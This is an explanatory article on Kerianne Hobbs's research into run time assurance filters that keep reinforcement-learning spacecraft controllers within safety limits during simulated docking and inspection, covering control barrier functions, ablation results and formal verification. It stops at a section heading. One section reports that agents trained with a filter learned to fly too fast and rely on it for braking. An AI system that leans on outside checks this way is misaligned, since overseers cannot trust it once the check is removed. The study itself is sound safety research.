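# Kerianne Hobbs's research on safe autonomy for spacecraft docking and inspection

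## Why the Air Force lab wanted learned spacecraft controllers, and how they are kept within limits

Kerianne Hobbs is an aerospace engineer who studies how to keep aircraft and spacecraft safe when software steers them. At the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), she led a team that trained neural networks to fly one spacecraft close to another, either to dock with it or to inspect it. Before reaching the thrusters, every command passed through separate software that changed it if it would have broken a safety limit. Engineers call this kind of safety filter run time assurance (RTA). Hobbs co-wrote many of the team's papers, and colleagues including Kyle Dunlap, Nathaniel Hamilton and David van Wijk were first authors on many of the experimental ones.

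### From fighter jets to satellites

Hobbs came to safety filters through her work on fighter aircraft. According to a University of Houston seminar notice (2022), she worked on automatic collision avoidance for the F-16 from 2011 to 2014 and on methods for verifying autonomous systems from 2012 to 2020. The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) continuously predicts the path the jet would follow if it pulled up immediately. When that path comes too close to the terrain, the computer takes control, rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g.

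*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes how this worked in May 2016, when a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g. The jet fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds before Auto GCAS pulled it out of the dive. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (Hobbs and Li, 2023) credits the system with saving 13 pilots in 12 F-16s. The system contains no machine learning, and the controller it guards against is the human pilot.

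Its designers' first requirement was to do no harm, their second was not to interfere, and their third was to prevent collisions. Pilots would have switched off a system that took control too often. In a 1995 study, pilots flew toward the ground at various speeds and dive angles and pulled up when they stopped feeling comfortable. From the results, the designers concluded that a recovery starting less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment would not count as a nuisance. The spacecraft filters inherit this aim of interfering as little as possible.

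Hobbs's doctoral thesis, finished at Georgia Tech in 2020, was about how to develop safety requirements for collision avoidance systems and state them formally. The limits her team later imposed on simulated spacecraft grew out of that work. Also in 2020, she started the AFRL team to work on the safety of AI-based autonomy in air and space. Castrejon (2023), in *AFRL researcher impacts community with runtime assurance*, quotes her calling such a system "pretty much the ultimate challenge."

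The 2021 text on run time assurance was the preprint of a 38-page tutorial that became the cover article of *IEEE Control Systems Magazine* in 2023. Hobbs was the lead author, with Mark Mote, Matthew Abate, Samuel Coogan and Eric Feron. The tutorial mostly synthesizes earlier work. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon had described switching filters in the 1990s, and control theorists developed optimizing filters in the 2010s. The tutorial put both under one set of definitions, which the spacecraft papers build on.

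Hobbs was still at AFRL when the overview paper on its spacecraft program came out in 2025. By October 2026 she was leading research on space vehicle autonomy and trust at The Aerospace Corporation, a nonprofit that advises US government space programs.

### What the laboratory wanted

The spacecraft program was Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space, or STARS, a three-year AFRL effort aimed at satellite servicing. One reason for the program, according to Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues (2025) in *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program*, was that controlling satellites takes a lot of human labor. Autonomy could reduce that labor and let a few operators supervise many spacecraft. The researchers also expected safety to improve, because in a design with several layers, one layer can catch a bad command that another misses.

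STARS had four technical objectives: neural network controllers for several satellites at once, safety filters that let a mission continue, an interface for the human operator, and a place to test all of it together. When a satellite detects a fault today, it often enters "safe mode," in which it charges from its solar panels and tries to contact the ground. This protects the satellite but stops the mission. The STARS filters were instead meant to correct a dangerous command and then immediately hand control back.

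The operator is "on the loop", meaning that the spacecraft acts without waiting for approval while the operator watches, chooses among trained networks, adjusts the safety limits and can override everything with scripted commands. Members of the US Space Force advised the team on the interface design, but a proper study with experienced operators had not taken place as of 2025. The mission was hypothetical, and AFRL was not developing the software for a particular satellite.

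In 2005, NASA's DART (Demonstration of Autonomous Rendezvous Technology) spacecraft was supposed to approach a cooperative, passive satellite without help from the ground. After a series of faults, it collided with the satellite. The accident shows that an autonomous spacecraft can hit its target even when the target does nothing to make the approach harder. It is not evidence against neural networks in particular, because DART ran pre-programmed software.

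Two years later the Orbital Express experiment succeeded at autonomous rendezvous, capture, refueling and fly-around inspection without a learned controller. The STARS paper gives limited onboard computing power as one reason for using learned controllers. Processors that can withstand radiation are often a decade or more behind those on the ground, and conventional methods that optimize a maneuver on board can overload them. Training a network takes a lot of computation, but that happens on the ground, and running the trained network takes little.

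The larger obstacle is what *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues, 2026) calls the "trust gap." Operators do not trust these systems because they have had too little testing, and this lack of trust limits the chances to test them. A failed test in orbit can destroy the spacecraft and scatter debris into the paths of others. A safety filter is one way to break this cycle, since it could let operators try an unproven controller without risking the satellite.

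### How a network learns to steer

The docking and inspection experiments involve a chief spacecraft, which stays on its orbit, and a deputy, which the controller moves around the chief. Some inspection experiments have several deputies. Engineers describe a deputy's position in Hill's frame, a set of coordinates that travels with the chief. One axis points from the center of the Earth out through the chief, another points along the chief's direction of travel, and the third is perpendicular to the plane of the orbit.

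The Clohessy-Wiltshire equations predict how the deputy moves in this frame when the chief's orbit is circular and the two are close together. A deputy above the chief accelerates upward, and the effect grows with height. Moving upward also makes the deputy accelerate backward along the orbit, and moving forward makes it accelerate upward. A deputy that only thrusts toward the chief will therefore drift off the straight line between them.

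Under the same equations, a deputy on the chief's own orbit, ahead or behind, can stay there without thrust. With the right starting velocity, a deputy can also coast around the chief in an ellipse twice as long as it is high. A spacecraft in trouble can move to one of these paths.

The controller learns through reinforcement learning (RL) in a simulation of this motion. At each step the network receives an observation, such as the deputy's position and velocity, and outputs an action, such as a thrust. The simulator computes the new state and a reward, a number that is high when the deputy does what the designers want. After a batch of attempts, an algorithm adjusts the network's weights so that well-rewarded actions become more likely. This cycle repeats for thousands or even millions of simulated runs. The finished networks are small by current standards, typically with two to six hidden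 layers of 32 to 512 nodes each. After training, the weights usually stay fixed, and the same observation always produces the same command.

Designers can put safety into the reward by subtracting points for a near miss. But it is hard to decide how many points to subtract, and a penalty during training does not guarantee what the network will do in operation.

### One command through the filter

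The network produces a desired thrust command, $u_{des}$. The filter takes this command and the current state $x$, which lists the deputy's position, velocity and anything else the safety limits depend on. It returns $u_{act}$, the command sent to the thrusters.

The filter needs a definition of safety in numbers. Each limit becomes a function $h_i(x)$ that is zero or positive when the spacecraft meets the limit and negative when it does not. The safe set consists of all the states that meet all $M$ limits:

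$$C_S=\{x : h_i(x)\ge 0 \ \text{ for } i=1,\dots,M\}$$

These functions need to account for how hard the vehicle can brake. A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour has not hit anything yet, but it can't stop in time. In the tutorial, Hobbs and colleagues therefore separate the states that obey the rules now from the smaller group in which the controller can keep obeying them forever, and they use the name "safe set" only for the smaller group.

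The simplest example is a spacecraft moving in a straight line toward an obstacle. If its maximum acceleration is 1 m/s² in either direction, it can still stop in time as long as $h = 2d - v^2$ is at least zero, where $d$ is its distance from the obstacle in meters and $v$ is its approach speed in meters per second.

Next comes the condition that keeps the state inside the safe set, the control barrier inequality:

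$$\nabla h_i(x)\cdot\big(f(x)+g(x)\,u\big)+\alpha\big(h_i(x)\big)\ \ge\ 0$$

Here $f(x)$ is the motion the spacecraft would have with its thrusters off, $g(x)$ describes how thrust changes the motion, and $u$ is a candidate command. The gradient $\nabla h_i(x)$ gives the change in $h_i$ for a small change in each part of the state, so the first term is the rate at which $h_i$ changes under that command. The function $\alpha$ is zero at zero and increases from there, so the inequality lets $h_i$ fall quickly when the spacecraft is far from the limit but does not let it fall at all at the limit. A function $h_i$ is a control barrier function if it always leaves at least one command that satisfies the inequality.

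The optimizing filter then looks for the permitted command nearest to the one requested:

$$u_{act}=\underset{u\in U}{\arg\min}\ \|u-u_{des}\|^2 \quad\text{subject to the inequality above for every } i$$

$U$ is the set of commands the thrusters can deliver, and the double bars denote the distance between two commands. If $u_{des}$ already satisfies every inequality, the nearest permitted command is $u_{des}$ itself, so it passes through unchanged. The papers call this design an active set invariance filter.

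In the straight-line example, with $\alpha(h)=h$, the inequality becomes $-2v(1+u)+2d-v^2\ge 0$. If the deputy is 1 meter away, closing at 1 m/s, and the network commands full thrust toward the obstacle ($u=1$), the inequality limits $u$ to at most $-0.5$, so the filter sends half braking thrust instead. At the same speed but more than 2.5 meters away, the filter would pass the full-thrust command unchanged.

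The example also shows why distance alone makes a poor limit. Thrust affects speed directly but distance only through speed, so with $h=d$ the inequality does not contain the command $u$, and the filter cannot enforce it by adjusting $u$.

A switching filter is cruder. It computes the state the spacecraft would reach one step later under the network's command. If that state is in the safe set, the command goes through; otherwise, a backup controller takes over, one simple enough for engineers to verify in advance. From the same starting point, with steps of a tenth of a second, a switching filter would allow full thrust for two more steps and then brake at full power. It acts later and much more abruptly, and near the limit it can switch back and forth between the two controllers, which wears out hardware. Some designs prevent this by keeping the backup in control until a separate release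 condition is met, as Auto GCAS does until the jet is clear of the terrain.

The optimizing filter intervenes earlier and more gently, and it can handle many limits in a single calculation. However, it requires more computation, as well as derivatives of the motion and of every limit.

### Limits written in advance and limits checked by prediction

In the braking example, the formula for $h$ is known before the flight, and the filter only has to evaluate it. Hobbs and colleagues call such limits explicit. The speed limit in the docking experiments, which tightens as the deputy nears the chief, is also explicit. Explicit limits take little computation to check on board. But engineers may not be able to find a formula that accounts for everything a complicated vehicle can do, and the formulas they do find often rule out many safe states.

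An implicit limit has no such formula. Instead, the filter simulates what would happen if the backup controller took over. It counts the state as safe if the predicted path satisfies the rules throughout and ends somewhere the spacecraft can stay indefinitely, such as one of the fuel-free ellipses.

In a simulated case in the tutorial, a 50-kilogram spacecraft had to stay at least half a kilometer from its target and slow down as it approached. The spacecraft followed the main controller's command as long as the backup controller found a path from the next predicted state to a safe coasting orbit. When that search failed, the backup command replaced the main controller's.

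Prediction is easier to adapt to changing surroundings, since engineers can update the simulation instead of deriving a new formula. However, it requires computing time in flight, and its errors grow with the length of the predicted path. Either kind of limit works with either kind of filter. Auto GCAS, for instance, is a switching filter with an implicit limit.

### Why filter commands when one could prove the network safe?

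The most reassuring option would be to prove, before launch, that the network never issues a dangerous command. The STARS team tried this with researchers at Stanford on a network that docks a spacecraft in two dimensions. They proved that the deputy would eventually dock from anywhere in a bounded region around the chief, and that it would never hit the chief too fast. Hobbs and colleagues regard the result as state of the art, but the method as limited to networks with few inputs and outputs and to fairly simple motion. In 2026 they still considered such proofs impractical for complex spacecraft control.

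Hobbs's alternative, she told Castrejon, is to wrap the AI controller in a filter. The filter treats the network as a black box, so verifying the filter gets no harder as the network grows, and engineers need not repeat the verification when they retrain the network. This is a strong practical argument for the filter, because RL researchers retrain constantly. Hobbs and Li call this approach, known as run time assurance, the most likely near-term route to certifying advanced controllers until there are better ways to prove properties of networks. In 2017, the standards body ASTM published a first standard for using it in unmanned aircraft.

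The filter can stop a bad network from steering the spacecraft into the chief, but it cannot make the network finish an inspection. It also adds cost and more parts that can fail, and the tutorial advises against it wherever a simple controller would do the job or engineers can verify the main controller exhaustively. Engineers also have to verify the filter itself, which is one argument for the simpler switching design.

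The guarantee applies to a model of the spacecraft, and it no longer holds if the real spacecraft differs significantly from that model. Engineers can add a bounded disturbance to the model and require the inequality to hold for every value in that range, but they have to choose the right range. The guarantee also requires a command that the thrusters can carry out and that satisfies all the inequalities at once. The tutorial recommends keeping a backup controller ready in case the calculation finds no such command.

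The filter also relies on sensors to estimate the state, so a sensor fault can make its corrections dangerous. With a faulty navigation unit, for example, Auto GCAS could roll a jet upside down and pull it into the ground. Its designers therefore added hardware and software checks that block the automatic recovery when a subsystem it relies on has failed. The pilot then flies without the protection until the fault clears.

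## Docking in simulation and the effect of training with a safety filter

The docking experiments run entirely in software. A 12-kilogram deputy starts 100 to 150 meters from the chief, with thrusters that produce up to 1 newton along each axis. To dock, it must come within a set distance of the chief, the docking radius, at less than 0.2 m/s. If it crosses that radius any faster, the simulator records a crash. The simulator models both spacecraft as points without size or orientation, so "docking" means arriving slowly, without contact or latching.

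In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) started the deputy at rest and used a docking radius of 20 meters. In *Investigating the Impact of Choice on Deep Reinforcement Learning for Space Controls*, Hamilton, Dunlap and Hobbs (2024) reduced the radius to 10 meters, let the deputy start in motion and allowed it more time. Success rates from the two studies are therefore not directly comparable.

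### A speed limit based on orbital motion

The deputy also has to slow down on the way in. In the 2024 version, its speed $v$ in meters per second must satisfy

$$v \le 0.2 + 2n(d-10)$$

where $d$ is its distance from the chief in meters and $n$ is the chief's orbital rate. The experiments use $n = 0.001027$ rad/s, or one orbit about every 102 minutes. At 100 meters, the limit is $0.2 + 2 \times 0.001027 \times 90$, or about 0.385 m/s. At 10 meters it is 0.2 m/s, the maximum docking speed.

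The slope of $2n$ comes from the fuel-free ellipses on which a deputy can coast around the chief. On an ellipse in the chief's orbital plane, the deputy is closest when directly above or below the chief, at a distance $b$ and a speed of $2nb$. At the far ends of the ellipse, it is twice as far away and moves half as fast. Its speed is therefore never more than $2n$ times its distance, so the limit permits every such ellipse. With a smaller slope, the filter would push a deputy off the larger ellipses, where a spacecraft in trouble is supposed to wait.

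The 2022 study used a slightly looser limit, $v \le 0.2 + 2nd$, which allows 0.241 m/s at the edge of its 20-meter docking radius. A deputy arriving at 0.22 m/s would be within the limit but still count as a crash. The filter could therefore enforce its limits perfectly without guaranteeing a safe docking.

### Four filters on a conventional controller

Dunlap, Hibbard and colleagues, including Hobbs, tested the filters without machine learning in *Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking* (2021). A conventional main controller flew the spacecraft aggressively toward the chief from almost 10 kilometers away, without regard for the limits. The speed limit had a slope of $4n$, which also leaves room for ellipses tilted out of the orbital plane. The team tried switching and optimizing filters, each with explicit and with implicit limits.

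All four filters kept the deputy within the limits. The explicit switching filter let it fly at the speed limit, while the optimizing filters began to slow it earlier and kept it below the limit. The implicit switching filter switched rapidly between the main and backup controllers. The explicit switching filter took the least computation time. The explicit optimizing filter took 3.25 times as long, and the implicit filters took 11 to 13 times as long.

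The implicit filters predicted only five seconds ahead. In that time, full thrust along one axis changes the deputy's speed by about 0.4 m/s. A five-second prediction can catch an imminent violation but is too short to show that the deputy would reach a safe ellipse, and a longer prediction would take more computation. Dunlap and colleagues recommended explicit limits wherever engineers can find a formula. They preferred switching filters for slow processors and fast simulations, and optimizing filters for physical tests and real operations.

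Dunlap, Mote, Delsing and Hobbs then compared filters while a network was learning to dock in two dimensions. Their paper, *Run Time Assured Reinforcement Learning for Safe Satellite Docking*, appeared at a conference in 2022 and in a journal in 2023. The 2022 ablation study examined the same question on a much larger scale.

### What 880 trained agents learned from the filter

Hamilton and colleagues, with Hobbs as the last author, ran an ablation study, which changes or removes one part of a system at a time to find out what that part does. They trained 880 agents in 88 combinations of task, algorithm, filter and training configuration. They repeated each combination with ten random seeds because chance alone can decide whether training succeeds. Eighty of the combinations involved docking in two or three dimensions, and the other eight involved balancing a pendulum.

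The study used two learning algorithms, proximal policy optimization (PPO) and soft actor-critic (SAC). PPO learns from actions chosen by the current version of the network. SAC can also learn from actions chosen in other ways, and it rewards the network for trying unfamiliar actions.

The experiments used five training configurations. Two had no filter. In one of these the agent trained normally, and in the other it lost points for breaking a limit. The remaining three kept the filter on throughout training. The first changed nothing else, the second subtracted 0.001 points for each step in which the filter intervened, and the third recorded the filter's command as if the network had chosen it.

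After training, each agent attempted the task 100 times with the filter on and 100 times with it off. The table shows the percentage of successful dockings in two dimensions for PPO, first with the filter on, then with it off.

| Training configuration | Explicit switching | Explicit optimizing | Implicit switching | Implicit optimizing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 60 / 47 | 61 / 37 | 73 / 27 | 49 / 20 |
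| No filter, penalty for violations | 67 / 68 | 68 / 69 | 91 / 93 | 78 / 76 |
| Filter, no penalty | 85 / 83 | 96 / 23 | 92 / 34 | 96 / 19 |
| Filter, penalty for interventions | 88 / 89 | 93 / 80 | 73 / 46 | 95 / 77 |
| Filter's command recorded | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 2 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

Agents trained with an optimizing filter and no penalty docked 96% of the time with the filter on and about 20% of the time with it off. They had learned to fly too fast and leave the braking to the filter. The explicit optimizing filter intervened in 288 of the 327 steps in an average attempt, and when it was turned off, the same agents broke a limit in 127 of 137 steps.

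These agents depended on the filter because of how they were trained. The algorithm stored the network's original command with the reward that followed the filter's correction. An unsafe command could therefore receive as much reward as a safe one, so the rewards did not teach the network to brake.

The success rates don't fully reflect this dependence. Without the filter, agents trained with the explicit switching filter and no penalty docked in 83% of attempts, but they broke a limit in 155 of 230 steps on the way. Agents penalized in training when the filter intervened took about three times as long to dock and broke a limit in only about one step per attempt.

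Penalizing interventions usually reduced agents' dependence on the filter. In three dimensions with the implicit switching filter, the penalty raised success from 50% to 89% with the filter on, and from 44% to 92% with it off. In two dimensions, however, the success rate of agents trained with the same filter and penalty still fell from 73% to 46% when the filter was turned off. Dependence also varied with the random seed, and the study did not test larger or smaller penalties.

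A dependent network can dock well as long as the filter works, but if a fault forces the operator to switch the filter off, the spacecraft is left with a controller that never learned to slow down. This weakens the case for several layers of safety, which rests on one layer still working when another fails.

Recording the filter's command under PPO produced agents that almost never docked. Hamilton and colleagues think the filter's corrections kept the network from exploring alternatives. Overall, they found it most effective to penalize violations and train without a filter. When training itself must be safe, they recommend using a filter and penalizing its interventions. They favored the explicit switching filter for training because it intervenes late and exposes the network to more varied situations.

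The ranking of filters is less certain than the finding about dependence. The agents in the second row of the table trained without a filter, so their training should be the same in all four columns. Yet their success with the filter off ranges from 68% to 93%. Evidently, the same training configuration can produce differences of 20 points or more.

In three dimensions, the implicit optimizing filter intervened at practically every step. Agents trained without a filter docked 80% of the time on their own but only 3% of the time with this filter on. The study does not explain the drop, but a fault in the filter's design or settings seems likely.

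### Unfair comparisons in safe learning research

Hamilton and colleagues had also tried to reproduce earlier studies of safe reinforcement learning using the original code. They found comparisons set up in ways that favored the new, safer methods. In some studies, the safe agents started from easier positions than the ordinary ones. In others, the ordinary agents had to keep learning after a crash, so they were trying to learn an impossible recovery as well as the task. In still others, researchers tuned the settings of their own method but left the competing method at its defaults.

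When the team removed these advantages, almost all the claimed improvements disappeared, although the paper gives no figures for the failed reproductions. The team also criticized studies that report only one random seed, because researchers can then pick a lucky run.

Their own comparison of PPO and SAC has a similar weakness. SAC docked in no more than about 11% of attempts in any configuration, and the authors acknowledge that the reward values were chosen with PPO in mind, so the docking results give little support to their conclusion that algorithms like PPO benefit more from training with a filter.

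The team later applied this kind of training to inspection in *Run Time Assured Reinforcement Learning for Six Degree-of-Freedom Spacecraft Inspection* (Dunlap, Bennett and colleagues, 2024), where the deputy also controls its orientation. In September 2026, *SCoCaT*, by other researchers, proposed a method for safe docking that treats safety limits as constraints during learning.

### Continuous thrust or a few fixed settings

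Spacecraft operators usually prefer thrusters that are either fully on or off, but RL researchers often let a network choose any thrust within a range. Such a network almost never picks exactly zero, so it keeps burning small amounts of fuel. Hamilton and colleagues trained 480 agents with PPO to find out which approach works better. They compared continuous thrust with 3 to 101 evenly spaced settings per axis, and also compared maximum thrusts of 1 and 0.1 newtons.

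For docking, continuous thrust of up to 0.1 newtons gave the best balance of success and fuel use, with a success rate of 84% and 11.6 m/s of delta-v, the total change in velocity produced by the thrusters. Several sets of fixed thrust settings reached 100% but used far more fuel. One with 101 settings up to 1 newton used 293 m/s, and one with five settings up to 0.1 newtons used 77 m/s. Agents with only three settings had a success rate of zero at either thrust limit.

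The study calculates these scores by sorting the results, discarding the top and bottom quarters, and averaging the rest. Because each attempt either succeeds or fails, a score of 84% means that about 67% of all attempts succeeded, and a score of 100% means only that at least 75% did. The controllers' ranking is unchanged, but none of them was shown to dock every time.

Fine control matters near the chief because the permitted speeds are low. One second of thrust at 1 newton changes the deputy's speed by 0.083 m/s, over 40% of the maximum docking speed. The team also tried nine thrust settings spaced more closely near zero, from 0.001 to 1 newton in either direction. This set had a 100% success rate and used 43 m/s of delta-v, which was better than most of the evenly spaced sets but still almost four times as much as continuous thrust used. But the continuous agents were slow. Since they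 also approached gently and stayed within the speed limit, many of their failures were probably timeouts.

The result was different for inspection, where the deputy flies around the chief to view 99 points on its surface and can follow a broad path without delicate corrections. Hamilton and colleagues judged that three thrust settings per axis worked best (off, and 0.1 newtons in either direction). Agents with these settings saw about 97 points on average and used 5.2 m/s. Agents with continuous thrust up to the same maximum saw all 99 but used 10.8 m/s, so the better choice depends on how much the last few points matter. Later work examined other design choices. *Investigating the Impact of Observation Space Design Choices On Training Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for example, studied what information the network receives.

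### Proving that a network will dock

The work with Stanford on proving a two-dimensional docking network safe produced two papers. Hobbs coauthored one of them, Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024), *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers*.

The team began with an existing docking network with two hidden layers of 256 nodes each. Marabou, a program that searches for inputs on which a network breaks a stated rule, found many failures. In one, the deputy started less than a meter from the chief and flew steadily away before turning back. The researchers therefore trained a network that was easier to check, with 20 nodes per layer, simpler mathematical functions and fewer inputs. They also started the deputy within 5 meters of the chief during training, instead of within 150.

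They proved that within 12 steps the new network would either bring the deputy closer to the chief or slow it down. They measured distance as $|x|+|y|$ and speed as $|\dot{x}|+|\dot{y}|$ to keep the calculation simple. Along each axis, the result covers every position up to 25 meters from the chief and every velocity up to 0.2 m/s. Speed cannot keep falling forever, so the deputy must eventually move closer. But it could then drift away again, so this does not prove that it docks. They left the rest of the proof to future work.

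The full proof is in a companion paper that thanks Hobbs but does not list her as an author: Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024), *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates*. It uses a second network, called a certificate, that assigns a number $V(x)$ to each state $x$. If $x'$ is the state one step later, the certificate has to satisfy three conditions:

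$$\begin{aligned}
V(x) &\le \beta && \text{at every starting state}\\
V(x)-V(x') &\ge \varepsilon && \text{at each step before docking, while } V(x)\le\beta\\
V(x) &\ge \alpha && \text{at every unsafe state}
\end{aligned}$$

Here $\alpha > \beta$ and $\varepsilon > 0$. The number starts at or below $\beta$ and keeps falling, so the deputy can never enter an unsafe state, such as one above the speed limit. The number also has a lower bound, so it cannot fall forever, and the deputy must eventually dock.

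The researchers trained the controller and certificate together. Whenever Marabou found a state that broke a condition, they added similar states to the training data and tried again. A single controller and certificate worked for starting positions up to 3 meters from the chief along each axis, but only in two of five attempts. Every attempt at 4 and 5 meters exceeded the 12-hour limit. The team then linked five controllers, each bringing the deputy into the region where the next could take over. This extended the proof to 11 meters and took just under six hours in the fastest runs.

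In 4,000 simulated trials in the same paper, a network with two layers of 32 nodes docked every time but kept to the speed limit in only 5% of trials. A network with 64 nodes per layer docked and kept to the speed limit every time.

The proven region is still much smaller than the 100 to 150 meters at which the ordinary docking task begins. The method also becomes harder to use as the motion gets more complicated. Two-dimensional docking has four state variables, three-dimensional docking has six, and a spacecraft that also turns has at least twelve. If the software divided each variable's range into ten parts, it would have to check 10,000 combinations for four variables, a million for six and a trillion for twelve. The time needed to check each combination can also grow very quickly with the size of the network.

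Other methods failed even on the small problem. One divided the possible states into a grid and checked which cells the deputy could reach from each cell. Because each cell contained many states, the calculation produced loops and escape routes that it could not rule out, even with a finer grid.

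## Inspection in simulation with limits on collision, fuel and pointing

A servicing spacecraft has to inspect a satellite from all sides before repairing or refueling it. The simplest simulated version of this task is in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Spacecraft Inspection using Illumination* (2023), by van Wijk, Dunlap and colleagues, with Hobbs as last author.

The chief is a sphere with a radius of 10 meters and 99 evenly spaced points on its surface. The deputy starts 50 to 100 meters away, has the same mass and thrusters as in the docking task, and receives a new command every 10 seconds. The simulator does not model the deputy's orientation and treats its camera as always pointing at the chief. A point counts as inspected once it is in view and sunlit. An attempt ends when the deputy has inspected every point, comes within 15 meters of the chief's center, moves more than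 800 meters away, or runs out of time after two orbits (about 3.4 hours).

In Hill's frame, the Sun appears to circle the chief once per orbit. At any time half of the sphere is dark, and sunlight takes about half an orbit, or 51 minutes, to reach all of the dark half, so moving the deputy faster does little to speed up the inspection.

The agent gains 0.1 for each new point it sees, loses 1 for a crash and receives a penalty for the delta-v it uses. The fuel penalty was hard to set because agents ended the attempt as soon as they could if it was too high and ignored fuel if it was too low. The team started with a very low penalty and raised it in small steps as long as agents were seeing more than 90% of the points. At the maximum penalty, using 1 m/s of delta-v cancels the reward for one point. The agents with three thrust settings missed about two points but saved 5.6 m/s, which is a good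 trade by that measure. A mission that needs every point would set a different penalty. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the STARS team later trained agents that let an operator change such priorities during a mission, but the method was not mature enough for the operator interface.

The 2023 agents, which flew without a safety filter, saw 99.8% of the points and used 18.1 m/s in about 54 minutes. With a stricter lighting model from computer graphics, which also rejects points that are too bright or too dim, they saw 98.8% and used 16.3 m/s. These figures are averages of the middle half of the results, as in the docking studies.

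### What the network observes

The network in the 2023 study received eleven numbers: three for the deputy's position, three for its velocity, one for the Sun's angle, one for the number of points seen so far, and three for the direction to the largest group of unseen points. *Investigating the Impact of Observation Space Design Choices On Training Reinforcement Learning* tested which of the last three inputs the network needs. Hamilton, Dunlap and Hobbs trained agents with all eight combinations of these inputs, using ten random seeds for each.

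Agents that received only position and velocity had the highest success score, 83%, but used 13.6 m/s of delta-v. Agents that also received the Sun's angle and the direction to unseen points scored 71% and used 3.2 m/s. These scores correspond to about 67% and 61% of all attempts. The agents without the extra information also took almost 80% longer.

Agents performed worse when they received the count of points seen. Those given the count along with position and velocity used 56 m/s and almost never finished, and adding it to the best combination of inputs lowered the success score from 71% to 48%. The original designers had added these inputs one by one to help the agents learn and had never tried removing any. The team also compared coordinates centered on the chief with coordinates centered on the deputy. Using the same frame throughout mattered more than which frame they chose, although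 Hill's frame gave the best behavior.

### Eleven kinds of limit

The STARS team wrote eleven kinds of safety limit to address risks not covered above, such as the deputy flying too fast or pointing its camera at the Sun. The table's values for distance, speed and fuel come from Dunlap, van Wijk and Hobbs (2023), in *Run Time Assurance for Autonomous Spacecraft Inspection*. Most of the others come from the 2024 study by Dunlap and colleagues in which the deputy also turns. The communication limit comes from McQuinn, Hamilton and colleagues (2024), in *Run Time Assurance for Simultaneous Constraint Satisfaction During Spacecraft Attitude Maneuvering*.

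| Group | Limit | Example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance and speed | Separation | At least 10 m between centers | Prevent collisions with the chief or another deputy |
| | Speed near the chief | At most $0.2+2nd$ m/s | Make faults and collisions less dangerous |
| | Maximum distance | 1,000 m from the chief | Keep the deputy in its work area |
| | Coasting path | No collision in 500 s without thrust | Protect the chief if the deputy loses power |
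| | Speed along each axis | At most 1 m/s | Prevent aggressive maneuvers |
| Pointing | Sun avoidance | Camera at least 40° from the Sun | Protect the camera |
| | Communication | Antenna toward the ground station at scheduled times | Keep contact with operators |
| | Rotation rate | At most 2° per second | Prevent aggressive turns |
| Power and temperature | Temperature | At most 10 °C on one side | Protect components |
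| | Battery | At least 1 kJ | Keep the spacecraft running |
| Fuel | Total delta-v | At most 20 m/s | Stay within the fuel budget |

The coasting limit uses an exact solution of the Clohessy-Wiltshire equations to predict the deputy's path for 500 seconds with its thrusters off. That is only about a twelfth of an orbit, so a deputy that meets the limit could still drift into the chief later. The reward in the 2024 study covers a longer period. An agent that finishes its inspection loses a point instead of gaining one if its path would hit the chief within two days.

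### How fast the deputy may approach

As in the straight-line braking example, the separation limit has to leave the deputy room to stop. Braking at $a$ from a closing speed of $v_c$ takes $v_c^2/2a$ meters, and $d-10$ meters remain before the two spacecraft are too close, so

$$v_c \le \sqrt{2a(d-10)}$$

Full thrust provides an acceleration of 0.083 m/s². Within the permitted area, orbital motion can reduce this by about 0.005 m/s², which leaves $a = 0.078$ m/s². At 100 meters from the chief, the deputy may therefore close at up to $\sqrt{2\times0.078\times90}$, or about 3.7 m/s. The speed limit near the chief, the same as in the 2022 docking study, allows only about 0.4 m/s at that distance.

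On a straight approach to the chief, the separation limit is the stricter of the two only in the last third of a meter. It reduces the permitted closing speed to zero at 10 meters, where the other limit would still allow 0.22 m/s. The separation limit matters more between two deputies, because the other limit depends only on distance from the chief and would allow deputies far from the chief to collide. Since both deputies can brake, their permitted closing speed is $\sqrt{4a(D-10)}$, where $D$ is the distance between them.

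The filter can enforce a speed limit only if the thrusters can overcome orbital motion at its strongest. With the values in the 2023 study, this takes about a tenth of the available thrust.

### Pointing, power and conflicts between limits

In the 2023 study, the camera always faces the chief, so avoiding the Sun limits where the deputy can go. The deputy has to stay out of a cone on the chief's night side, which rotates as the Sun moves. This hinders the inspection little, because most of the points visible from inside that cone would be dark.

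Once the deputy can turn, the filter needs more mathematics. Reaction wheels, which are motor-driven wheels inside the spacecraft, turn it by spinning faster or slower. Their torque changes the rotation rate directly, but it changes the camera's direction only through the rotation rate, and the battery's charge only through the direction of the solar panels. The control barrier inequality for Sun avoidance or battery charge therefore does not contain the command. Engineers solve this by building a new function from the limit and its rate of change,

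$$\Psi_1 = \dot h + \alpha_1(h)$$

and applying the inequality to $\Psi_1$ instead. They repeat the step if the command still does not appear.

Even this fails for the battery when the panels face away from the Sun. They produce no power, and a slight turn doesn't change that, so the calculation cannot show which way to turn. Dunlap and colleagues solved the problem by subtracting from the battery limit a small multiple of the angle between the panels and the Sun, so that turning toward the Sun immediately improves the limit.

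With so many limits, there may be no command that satisfies them all. McQuinn and colleagues therefore gave the optimizing filter a way to relax some of them:

$$\min_{u,\,\delta}\ \|u-u_{des}\|^2+\sum_i w_i\,\delta_i^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \nabla h_i\cdot(f+g\,u)+\alpha(h_i)\ge\delta_i$$

A negative $\delta_i$ relaxes limit $i$. The weight $w_i$ is typically $10^{12}$, so the filter relaxes a limit only when it has no other solution. In the 2024 study, the filter could relax every limit except separation, and those limits all had the same weight. In the prototype STARS interface, an operator can rank the limits by dragging them up or down a list.

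### Why fuel needed a switching filter

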